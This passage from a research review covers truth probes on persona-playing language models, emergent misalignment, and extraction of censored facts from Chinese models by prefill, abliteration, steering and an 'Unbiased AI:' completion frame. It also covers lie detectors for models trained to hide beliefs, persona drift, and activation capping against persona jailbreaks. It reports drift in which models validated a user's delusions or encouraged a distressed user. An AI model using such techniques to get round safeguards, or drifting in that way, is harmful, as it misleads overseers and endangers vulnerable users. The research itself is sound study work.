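The prompted model's score for claims such as the existence of the aether fell, but by less than its score for claims that Darwin would have rejected. "Protection" here means that smaller drop, not that the model came to score the aether as true. After persona fine-tuning, period beliefs stood at 0.43 on the calibrated scale and period truths at 0.86. Training had raised the period beliefs by only 0.05, so they must have started at roughly 0.38. The probe probably scores an old scientific theory as less false than a claim that puts a city in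 the wrong country, even without the Darwin persona.

It is unclear how much of the protection comes from the particular character. In one control, the researchers replaced a persona's 32 biographical facts with facts about the other 14 personas, and Llama's gap at layer 30 fell only from 0.88 to 0.67. About three quarters of the effect therefore remained when the facts were about the wrong people, perhaps because any talk of historical figures makes old ideas fit the context better. With encyclopedia facts about topics such as Antarctica, the gap was still about 0.35. In Qwen3 8B, by contrast, the gap was 1.18 with the persona's own facts, and there was no gap with the controls.

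Another possibility is that the truth probe was detecting what the character would say. To test this, the researchers trained a second probe to separate period beliefs from matched falsehoods. It was 95% accurate, but its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The model's activations therefore encode whether a claim fits the period, but the truth probe mostly doesn't pick this up.

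### The demotion of modern truths

A model that had really adopted Darwin's worldview should also give less credence to claims Darwin would have rejected. But neither prompts nor example facts nor persona fine-tuning lowered the scores for truths he would have rejected, such as continental drift, significantly more than the scores for period truths.

Character training lowered Llama's probe scores at layer 56 by 0.15 more for rejected truths than for period truths. The trained model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But a character from 1882 is supposed to deny modern facts, so the denials may show only that the model played its part well. The drop in probe scores is more interesting because the model could play the part well without it.

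The probe result is also less secure, because it appears with a probe retrained on the character-trained model but not with the original model's probe. The rise in period beliefs is more robust. It was 0.20 with the retrained probe, 0.04 with the original one, and 0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction but recalibrated the scale on the trained model. Most of the rise also remained after they removed the direction that separates period beliefs from matched falsehoods. Period beliefs rose in all of these tests, but the size of the shift is very uncertain. On Qwen3 8B, the demotion of rejected truths was weak and appeared in only 10 of the 15 personas.

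Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning points the model at a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment gives it a different worldview. Part of their evidence is that the cosine between Llama's original and new truth directions was 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.97 after persona fine-tuning. But the 0.97 comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training. Character training therefore rotated the truth direction more than emergent misalignment did, so a large rotation alone isn't good evidence of a changed worldview.

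The other evidence for a changed worldview is stronger. When the researchers scored the misaligned model with the original model's probe, the lift for denials of atrocities rose from 0.29 to 0.48. The activations had therefore moved along the original truth direction, so the lift did not come only from retraining the probe. A Qwen model trained on insecure code also showed its largest lift on denials of atrocities, although nothing in that training concerned history.

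### Whether more training explains the difference

The misaligned models could have moved further simply because they had more training. To check, the researchers fine-tuned models on answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, using the same settings and number of examples as for emergent misalignment. The results for Llama were:

| Examples | Training | Probe lift | Defend rate | Consistent reasoning |
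|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Lovelace | −0.03 | 1.7% | 31.7% |
| 4,000 | Emergent misalignment | +0.18 | 49.2% | 90.0% |
| 7,049 | Lovelace | +0.17 | 3.3% | 25.8% |
| 7,049 | Emergent misalignment | +0.44 | 45.8% | 90.8% |

The differences in behaviour are far too large for the amount of training to explain. But this control uses only one persona and ordinary persona fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it how full character training would compare with the same amount of training. The lifts are also unstable. Training on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice gave a lift of 0.44 in this control and 0.28 in the main experiment, so a difference of 0.1 between two methods may mean little.

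### How well probe scores predict a defence

If probes and challenges both measure belief, a model should be more likely to defend claims that a probe rates as true. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the two measures for 1,800 period beliefs in the models with persona fine-tuning. The correlation within each persona averaged r = 0.21 and was positive for 14 of the 15 personas. The rate at which the models defended claims rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average probe score to about 27% at one standard deviation above it.

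The correlation of 0.21 is real but modest, and means the probe score accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in whether the model defends a claim. Some of the link could come from plausibility, because a plausible claim might both score higher and be easier to defend. But the correlation was still 0.15 when the researchers used the change in each score during training instead of the score itself. The true relationship could be stronger, because these scores come from layer 30, where the probe is less reliable in chat format. In the misaligned model, there was no link within groups of statements (r = −0.05).

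A builder can use a probe to compare ways of creating a persona, but not to predict whether the character will stand by a particular claim.

### Factuality readings that invert during a conversation

All of this assumes that a truth probe measures much the same thing whatever the model is doing. Lampinen and colleagues give the best reason to doubt this, by showing that a short conversation can disturb a probe. In their opposite-day test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, and in the two examples that follow it says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. This lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B on general factual questions from 99% to 12%.

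Lampinen and colleagues measured the activations as the model processed the answer "Yes" or "No". They tested both answers to every question, so they could compare how the model represented the right and wrong answers whichever one it would have given. They summarise the comparison with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q and a⁻ is the wrong one. Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the conversation changes the scores to −1 for "No" and 2 for "Yes", the question adds −3. A negative total means the probe overall scores wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

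The margin shrank after the announcement of opposite day and turned negative once the model had seen the examples. A probe for ethical answers flipped in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first probe had learned to detect the expected answer, which for a helpful assistant is normally the true one, so they included opposite-day examples when they trained the sturdier probe.

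They tested that probe on two conversations, replayed to Gemma as if it had written the assistant's side. One was a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, written by a language model, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some religious traditions) and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about consciousness or chakras, but not for general facts. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracy figures show:

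| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The probe still separated true from false on general facts, which shows that the long conversation had not simply broken it. The chakra conversation is the clearer case because people may dispute whether a language model is conscious.

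The researchers got similar results when they held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself instead of using someone else's script. The inversion was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. A larger model therefore offers no obvious protection, although the smallest model may just have been bad at following the conversation.

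### Roles that come and go

Several of the experiments suggest that the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs. When Gemma processed a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, its readings swung back and forth with each side's turns. In another experiment, the researchers ended the chakra conversation with one added exchange, in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticises them. The readings for chakra questions then moved much, but not all, of the way back towards the truth. A request for a review could not have restored knowledge that the model had lost.

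The weaker effect of explicit fiction also fits this explanation. Adding a story about a civilisation living inside the Sun to Gemma's context barely changed its readings on the story's subject. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed the readings somewhat more, though much less than the conversations did. The stories contain many false claims, so false content alone can't be enough to invert a reading. It seems to matter whether the conversation presents the claims as the assistant's own.

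Lampinen and colleagues caution that they used only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions, and that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. They also read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not directly test whether those representations affect what the model says. In a separate experiment, they steered the model just before it answered, along a direction that normally pushes it towards "Yes". This had the opposite effect on questions about chakras after the chakra conversation, but worked mostly as expected after the consciousness conversation.

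### Truth, plausibility or the expected answer

A probe can use anything that separates its true training examples from its false ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which a model knows a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer always match, so the researcher can't tell from the training data which one the probe has learned. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the expected answer will rank the true values backwards.

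In several models, a probe trained on conversations with allies gave almost perfectly inverted readings in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds recovered the true value from the same activations. An inverted reading is therefore not evidence that the model no longer represents the truth. An important limitation is that the prompt in the main experiments states the secret value, so the second probe might only be detecting a value copied from the prompt. That is easier than finding out whether a model playing Darwin still represents the aether as false.

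Jayabahu's argument explains the first opposite-day result well but the chakra result less well, because by then Lampinen and colleagues had trained their probe on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. But opposite day is only one such case, and Ying and colleagues found that a probe can work on some kinds of falsehood and fail on others until it is trained on them. A probe trained on many conversations like the one about chakras might still find the truth in a new one, but Lampinen and colleagues did not test this.

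Even a probe that identifies truth across many kinds of statement may not find what the model uses to answer, so knowledge can be readable in the activations without having much effect on what a character says. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along a direction that identified truth across all their kinds of statement, and this slightly weakened its preference for correct answers to factual questions. Most of the narrower directions slightly strengthened that preference. Jayabahu similarly found that the probe that recovered the secret value better was sometimes worse at changing the model's answer.

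Other work also finds that probe readings depend on the conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe trained on a model's first answers and left unchanged follows whichever answer the model keeps in later turns. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant context can noticeably change a sentence's position along a truth direction. It is therefore risky to interpret a single reading as a fixed belief.

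Probes seem to track more than the answer that suits the current role. A model prompted to play Darwin will say that the aether exists, so if probes tracked only the role, Sturgeon and colleagues should have found that system prompts greatly raised the scores for period beliefs. Instead, the prompts lowered the raw scores. Plausibility doesn't fully explain the readings either. A story about people living inside the Sun and a conversation about a chatbot that is a god are both implausible, but only the conversation inverted the probe readings.

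### Reconciling the findings

A probe may largely measure whether the model is treating a claim as true in the current context, which would fit most of these results. Without any special context, the model treats as true what it learned in training. A conversation can change how it treats the claims under discussion, and some kinds of training can have a more permanent effect.

The persuasive prompts used by Slocum and colleagues contain long arguments for a particular claim, so on this view it is unsurprising that standard probes then score the claim as true. In the chakra conversation, the assistant similarly asserts and elaborates the claims over many turns. Darwin's system prompt contains no argument for the aether, so the aether there is more like the general facts in Lampinen and colleagues' study, which kept their readings because the conversation was about something else.

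How open the pretence is may matter too. The Darwin prompt clearly assigns a role, just as a story is clearly fiction. The replayed conversations begin with the ordinary assistant, which gradually starts making strange claims as itself. Opposite day doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it is an open pretence and still inverted the first probe. But it also tells the model to answer every question wrongly, which a historical persona does not.

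Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. Lampinen and colleagues studied Gemma using answers in the assistant's turn, while Sturgeon and colleagues mainly studied Llama and put each statement in the user's turn. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their analysis with the statements in the assistant's turn, where Slocum and colleagues had put them, and found no significant change, so the statement's position is unlikely to be the main reason. Nobody has run the two studies' tests on the same model.

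Researchers could test this interpretation by giving a model the Darwin prompt, having it defend the aether for ten turns, and then probing the aether along with period beliefs that never came up. If discussing a belief is what changes its reading, only the aether should move towards true. Its score should then drop when the user asks the model to step out of the role and review what it said. If the scores for all the period beliefs rose together, that would suggest a long performance can shift a whole worldview, which the single statements in Sturgeon and colleagues' study could not show.

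Until then, a builder shouldn't rely on a truth probe to detect lies while a model plays a persona. After the chakra conversation, the probe would have labeled the false claims factual and flagged the correct answers as lies. A probe is more useful for comparing the same claim before and after training, with no conversation in the context. It also helps to use it alongside a challenge that gives the model a reason to drop the role.

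## Recovering facts that a model has been trained to withhold

Developers can train a model to withhold facts as well as to assert false ones. Models that researchers build to do this may be unrealistically easy to see through. Outside the laboratory, Chinese developers train their models to follow an official line on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse, change the subject or give false answers.

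A false answer alone doesn't show that a model is withholding the truth. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or keep secrets, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

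### Occasional correct answers

The simplest evidence that a model still knows a fact it withholds is that it sometimes states it. Qwen3 usually gives false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally answers truthfully. A correct "yes" or "no" could be luck, but a model is much less likely to guess specific details, such as that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996 and settled in the United States.

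If no correct answer turns up, the fact could still be there. A model that reveals a fact in 5% of its answers will leave it out of ten answers in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Even very large samples can miss what a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

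Researchers asked three small models about 1,700 ordinary facts, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. A classifier trained on the models' activations then scored the answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had never produced the correct answer. Nobody had trained these models to hide the facts, so a model can fail to state something it knows for reasons unrelated to censorship.

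Switching languages can also bring out a withheld fact. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. The English answers show it has the knowledge. The difference between languages is weaker evidence of political censorship, because Microsoft's Phi-4 also refused only in Chinese. But Phi-4 refused only provocatively worded questions, while the Chinese models refused even neutral ones.

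Counting refusals misses much of what these models withhold. On 16 Chinese-language prompts, Frank found that refusals fell from 25% in Qwen3-8B to zero in two Qwen3.5 models. But a judge model rated the newer models' answers 5.0 and the older model's 4.8 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that models avoided political questions without openly refusing in 23% of Chinese-language answers and 2% of English ones.

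A model may also avoid a Chinese topic because it is cautious about politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) checks for this by comparing how often models comply with requests about 50 accurate claims critical of China and requests about other, harmless political content. The two rates differed by less than ten percentage points for ten of the 19 models, which suggests that those ten have no strong filter specific to China.

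### Methods for getting honest answers

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested several ways to get withheld facts out of Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune the methods and 90 to test them. They counted a refusal as better than a falsehood when choosing questions, so the test contains many questions that draw false answers, and its error rates don't show how often these models give false answers about Chinese politics in general.

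The researchers built a list of true facts for each question by having GPT-4.1 mini answer it 20 times, splitting the answers into single claims and having another model check the claims. This gave more than 1,500 facts. They then sampled ten answers per question with each method. A judge model gave each answer what they call an honesty score, from 0 to 100, based on its accuracy and completeness, and checked whether the answer contradicted any of the facts.

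| Method | What it does | Honesty, 32B | Answers with a falsehood, 32B | Honesty, 8B | Answers with a falsehood, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks the question normally | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| System prompt | Tells the model to be honest or neutral | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Examples | Adds 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Assistant prefill | Writes the start of the model's answer | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
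| User prefill | Has the model finish a user's message | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| Plain-text completion | Drops the chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Abliteration | Removes a "refusal" direction from the weights | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Steering | Adds a "truthful" direction to the activations | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Trains on honest answers about other topics | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |

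GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0, and 3.9% of its answers contained a falsehood, but it had an advantage because the facts came from its own answers.

No method removed all the falsehoods. Some methods increased them in the smaller model, because it answered questions it would otherwise have refused. Abliteration cut its refusals from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of answers with a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. A method can also produce few falsehoods without recovering the facts. With user prefill, the smaller model wrote very short texts that hardly ever contained any facts.

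Pooling the ten answers to each question gives the best evidence that the models already knew the facts. A fact counted as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. By this measure, honesty fine-tuning raised the smaller model's share of recovered facts from 26.5% to 73.2%. None of the training examples concerned the sensitive topics, so they could not have taught the model these facts.

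### Why the methods work

Several of these methods may work by disrupting the model's training to withhold facts, rather than by making it more honest. Filling the context with random chat answers and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers also raised honesty scores. A developer who fine-tunes a persona into such a model could therefore weaken its censorship without meaning to.

Plain-text completion instead gives the model another character to play. The text presents a transcript in which "a censored Chinese AI system" dodges the question. A comment follows that a more objective AI would have answered differently, and the text ends with the label "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue from. The same model then supplies many of the facts that it withholds as the usual assistant. The persona selection model would predict this if the censorship belongs mainly to the assistant character.

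The two best methods that need no access to a model's weights also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 76.9 with examples and to 82.6 with plain-text completion. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 27.1 to 50.5 with examples and to 75.6 with plain-text completion. MiniMax-M2.5's score rose from 26.9 to 74.6 with examples. With plain-text completion, 5.6% of DeepSeek's answers and 13.8% of Qwen's still contained falsehoods.

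Interfering with a model's activations can damage its answers instead of revealing what it knows. Frank found a direction associated with politically sensitive topics and removed it. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but began to confuse events, for example describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Across the removal strengths tested, 39% of its answers described the wrong event and only 1% were accurate. Frank reports that three other models answered accurately after the same treatment, but their accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32 (46.9% to 53.1%).

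### Having the model check its own answers

A model that knows the truth might recognise its own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its earlier answers, presented them as another model's, and asked whether they were accurate. They excluded answers whose honesty score and factual record conflicted.

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds, was (80.9 + 91.7)/2 = 86.3%. GPT-4.1 mini reached 91.8% on the same answers. The smaller Qwen model wrongly flagged 29.0% of its truthful answers and scored 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini.

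The models did worse when asked, right after answering, whether they had said anything inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy fell to 75.3% and the smaller model's to 34.4%, which is worse than guessing. Someone checking a persona's answers should therefore present them as another model's work.

This is good evidence that the models can judge these answers more accurately than they write them. But propaganda has a recognisable style, and a model could flag an answer by its style alone, even if it lacked the facts. Asking the model to correct each false claim would test its knowledge better.

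Casademunt and colleagues suggest that detecting lies may be surprisingly easy, but the results of Cooney and colleagues are less encouraging. They trained 13 reasoning models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they held the belief. Detectors based on activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 81% to 85% when a prompt told the original models to lie, but only 50% to 65% on the 13 trained models. Cooney and colleagues did not test the method of showing a model its own answer as someone else's, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a detector that works on censored models may fail on a model trained to hide a different kind of information.

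### Reasoning that contains what the answer omits

A reasoning model's written steps may contain facts that its answer leaves out. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's written steps with its answers. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each. For comparison, they included 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

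For each topic, they calculated

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

If four words from the topic appear in the reasoning and one of them appears in the answer, the relevance is 25. It was zero for 72 topics, or about 11%, because the model reasoned about the topic but gave an answer that contained none of the topic's key words. Another 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply, with no reasoning to examine. Neither problem occurred with the 20 comparison topics.

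The 72 cases show that the model processed the topic before avoiding it, but not how much it knew, because the topic words were already in the prompt and the reasoning could repeat them. To find out what else was missing, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the answer that R1 should have given. V3's reply often included words such as "government", "transparency" and "data" that were missing from R1's answer.

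Some of these differences may come from the method. V3 received only the reasoning, as a new prompt, so it may have reviewed that text instead of answering the original question. This would explain why "comment" and "objective" were also among the words most often missing from R1's answers. A stronger test would check whether specific facts in the reasoning, such as a date or a death toll, appear in the answer.

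A model's reasoning does not always reveal facts missing from its answer. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 almost always left its reasoning empty when it refused. The reasoning can also repeat the Chinese government's position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's reasoning about Taiwan included the statement that the island has been part of China "since ancient times". Reasoning that matches the answer is therefore no evidence that the model has told everything it knows.

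### Probabilities of true and false statements

Researchers can also measure how probable a model finds a true statement, whether or not it would ever write it. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, did this for 31 facts that Chinese models tend to avoid. Each fact has a short context, one true completion and several false ones modelled on official accounts. The margin is

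margin = log P(true completion) − log P(most probable false completion)

A positive margin means that the model prefers the truth.

One context is "Tiananmen Square events". The true completion says that the government deployed military forces against civilian protesters in 1989. The false ones describe a patriotic celebration, a humanitarian mission by the army and a negotiated settlement. Suppose the true completion has a log-probability of −40.00 and the false ones have −57.96, −60.00 and −63.00 (invented figures that give the reported margin). Then

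margin = −40.00 − (−57.96) = 17.96

Since e^17.96 is about 63 million, the model finds the true sentence 63 million times as probable as the best false one.

Sanchez sorted the facts into four levels, from neutral to provocative:

| Wording | Facts | Truth preferred | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 | 8 | +3.95 |
| Pointed | 9 | 2 | −4.42 |
| Accusatory | 8 | 3 | −2.30 |
| Provocative | 5 | 1 | −6.18 |

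Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge but suppresses it as the wording gets more provocative. The margins don't establish this, because the facts change along with the wording. The neutral statement about Tiananmen concerns the army's role in 1989, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre. The provocative statement's margin of −17.56 doesn't show that the model would reject the neutral fact in provocative wording.

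The figures also come from a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, so post-training can't have produced the negative margins. Sentence length may matter too, because each extra token lowers a sentence's total probability, and the true statement about censorship is longer than some of its false alternatives. Measuring one fact in all four wordings, in both the base model and the finished assistant, would separate these explanations.

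Sanchez then added a small trainable network after the model's last layer and trained it to prefer the truth on 15 of the facts. Across three model sizes, the models then preferred the truth for 11% to 39% of the other 16 facts, compared with a reported 6.5% before. It is unclear whether the added network helped, because the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model had preferred the truth for 14 of the 31 facts, or 45%, in the earlier measurement. The reported increase is therefore not clear evidence that the models already knew these facts.

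### Whether a false belief belongs to the model or the persona

If the same weights give a false answer as one character and a true answer as another, the false belief seems to belong to the character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a test of this idea, in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 generated documents saying that Qwen3 believes something false. In one case, the documents said that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses zinc but that Qwen3 thinks it uses magnesium.

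The researchers then tested the model with system prompts that told it that it was Qwen3, told it that it was Claude, or asked it to role-play Qwen3, and also with no system prompt. In every case, the model said that Qwen3 held the false belief. But it tended to make the mistake itself more often when the prompt called it Qwen3, and most often when the prompt asked it to role-play Qwen3. In an example chosen for its contrast, the model said as Qwen3 that another enzyme works without lipoic acid, and invented a mechanism for this, but as Claude it correctly said that the enzyme needs lipoic acid.

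The correct answer under Claude's name shows that the model still had the fact. In such cases, the false belief is limited to the Qwen3 persona. A model that had learned the false claim as true should state it under any name.

The effect had limits. The model was much less likely to adopt harmful false beliefs, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only under industrial conditions. The effect was also small for a false belief about haemoglobin, even though that belief seemed harmless. The model repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under Claude's name as under Qwen3's. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it described Qwen3's mistake but did not make it.

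They consider this a negative result overall, because they had expected the model to imitate its persona's mistakes more strongly. They also think it very plausible that the model treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act like Qwen3. If so, the test shows that the model will imitate Qwen3's mistakes on request, but not that it does so by default. They suggest training the model to identify as a given persona without a system prompt, then asking the same questions.

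The name test would also be useful for censored models. Researchers could ask Qwen3-32B the 90 political questions under its own name and several others, without requesting honesty or mentioning censorship. If false answers were rarer under the other names, the censorship would be at least partly tied to the Qwen3 persona. If they were equally common, the censorship could still be tied to a more general assistant character, since plain-text completion changes much more than the name.

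## Keeping a persona stable over a long interaction

A false belief that belongs to one character may disappear when the model starts playing another. This can happen even if nobody changes the prompt, because a model can gradually move away from its starting persona. Researchers call this persona drift, and it can affect the default assistant as well as an assigned role.

### How to measure drift

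An obvious way to detect drift is to ask the same questions before and during a conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, did this with simulated clients who were seeking advice from a second model. They asked each client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation began, and again at intervals. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculated

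drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

Here A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer at turn t and E is the embedding model. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Suppose for simplicity that an embedding has only two numbers, and that the first answer gives (3, 4) and a later one gives (4, 3). Both have length 5, so

cos = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

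and the drift is 0.04.

The distance doesn't show what has changed or whether it should have. A simulated client who starts out terrified of losing a job and calms down after good advice gets a higher drift score, though a real person would change too. Rewording an answer also raises the score. Adding "not" may barely affect it, even though it reverses the meaning.

A judge model can instead score answers against a description of the persona. This method can ignore harmless rewording, but the scores depend on the judge and its instructions. Researchers with access to the weights can also measure how far the activations lie along an internal direction that represents the persona. This works on every reply without special questions, but it misses changes in the persona that don't shift the activations along that direction.

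None of these measures separates a drift in voice from a drift in belief unless the researcher designs it to. The embedding distance could easily be larger when a model playing Darwin slips into breezy modern sentences but still claims not to know about DNA than when it keeps its Victorian prose but starts explaining heredity with genes. A judge that relies on style could miss the change in belief. Truth probes don't fully solve the problem, since their readings can also change during a conversation.

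### Finding the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal direction that tracks how close a model is to its default assistant persona. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off.

They first had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded answers that did not express the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for the role, then calculated

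v = (average for the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

using only the roles that the model had fully adopted. The result, v, is the Assistant Axis. The calculation resembles the one for persona vectors, but it contrasts the assistant with hundreds of characters instead of contrasting a trait with its opposite.

The researchers also separately calculated the direction along which the role vectors differ most. It was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Roles like reviewer and consultant lay near one end, and roles like bard and ghost near the other. The default assistant was almost at one extreme. These models therefore seem to distinguish characters mainly by how much they resemble the assistant.

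Steering a model along the axis changes its behaviour. When a prompt told Qwen to be an economist and the user asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After being steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and similar helpers. This suggests that post-training builds the assistant partly from human characters the model had already learned, which is consistent with the persona selection model.

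### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other models act as users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, talks resembling therapy, and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each with up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt, so any drift was away from the default assistant.

All three models stayed within the assistant's normal range during coding and writing but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The result was the same whichever of three models played the user.

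Much of this movement depended on what the user had just written. An embedding of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away.

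If the latest message matters so much, changing the subject should bring back the assistant persona. In one example, a prompt made Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it supplied unethical information. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half the runs.

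Moving away from the assistant isn't harmful in itself. Angel and demon roles lay at similar distances from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across the roles in Qwen, position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn (r between 0.39 and 0.52). A monitor that only measures distance would therefore raise false alarms for harmless characters.

But some of the drift was dangerous. In a long conversation about AI consciousness, a simulated user mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind.

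### Limiting activations along the axis

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this with activation capping, which stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant. At each chosen layer, they replace the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis (taking v to have length 1) and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If an activation is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves it to 5. If it is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would push both activations by the same amount.

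They set τ close to the default assistant's average position and applied the cap to eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers, that assigned the model a persona. Without capping, these succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three original models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these same jailbreaks and ability tests, so results on new tests may be somewhat worse.

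They also replayed the worrying conversations with the same user messages. The capped models were more cautious about the user's theories and encouraged contact with other people. But a real user would have responded to the new replies, so the replays do not show how the whole conversations would have gone.

This method is less suitable for an assigned persona, because it pulls the model back towards the assistant. With the cap, Qwen still accepted the role of information broker but refused or redirected the unethical requests, so some role-play remains possible. But none of the four ability tests measures how well a model plays a character. To keep a Darwin persona stable, a builder would probably need to find a direction for Darwin and limit movement along that instead, and this new cap would need its own tests.

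### Drift in long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) appears to conflict with the finding that coding keeps the assistant stable. The researchers collected 57 real sessions from 29 users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Most of the work was software engineering, and the sessions had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. The researchers compared 23 models from ten organisations using one session with 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps, where each user or assistant message counts as a step.

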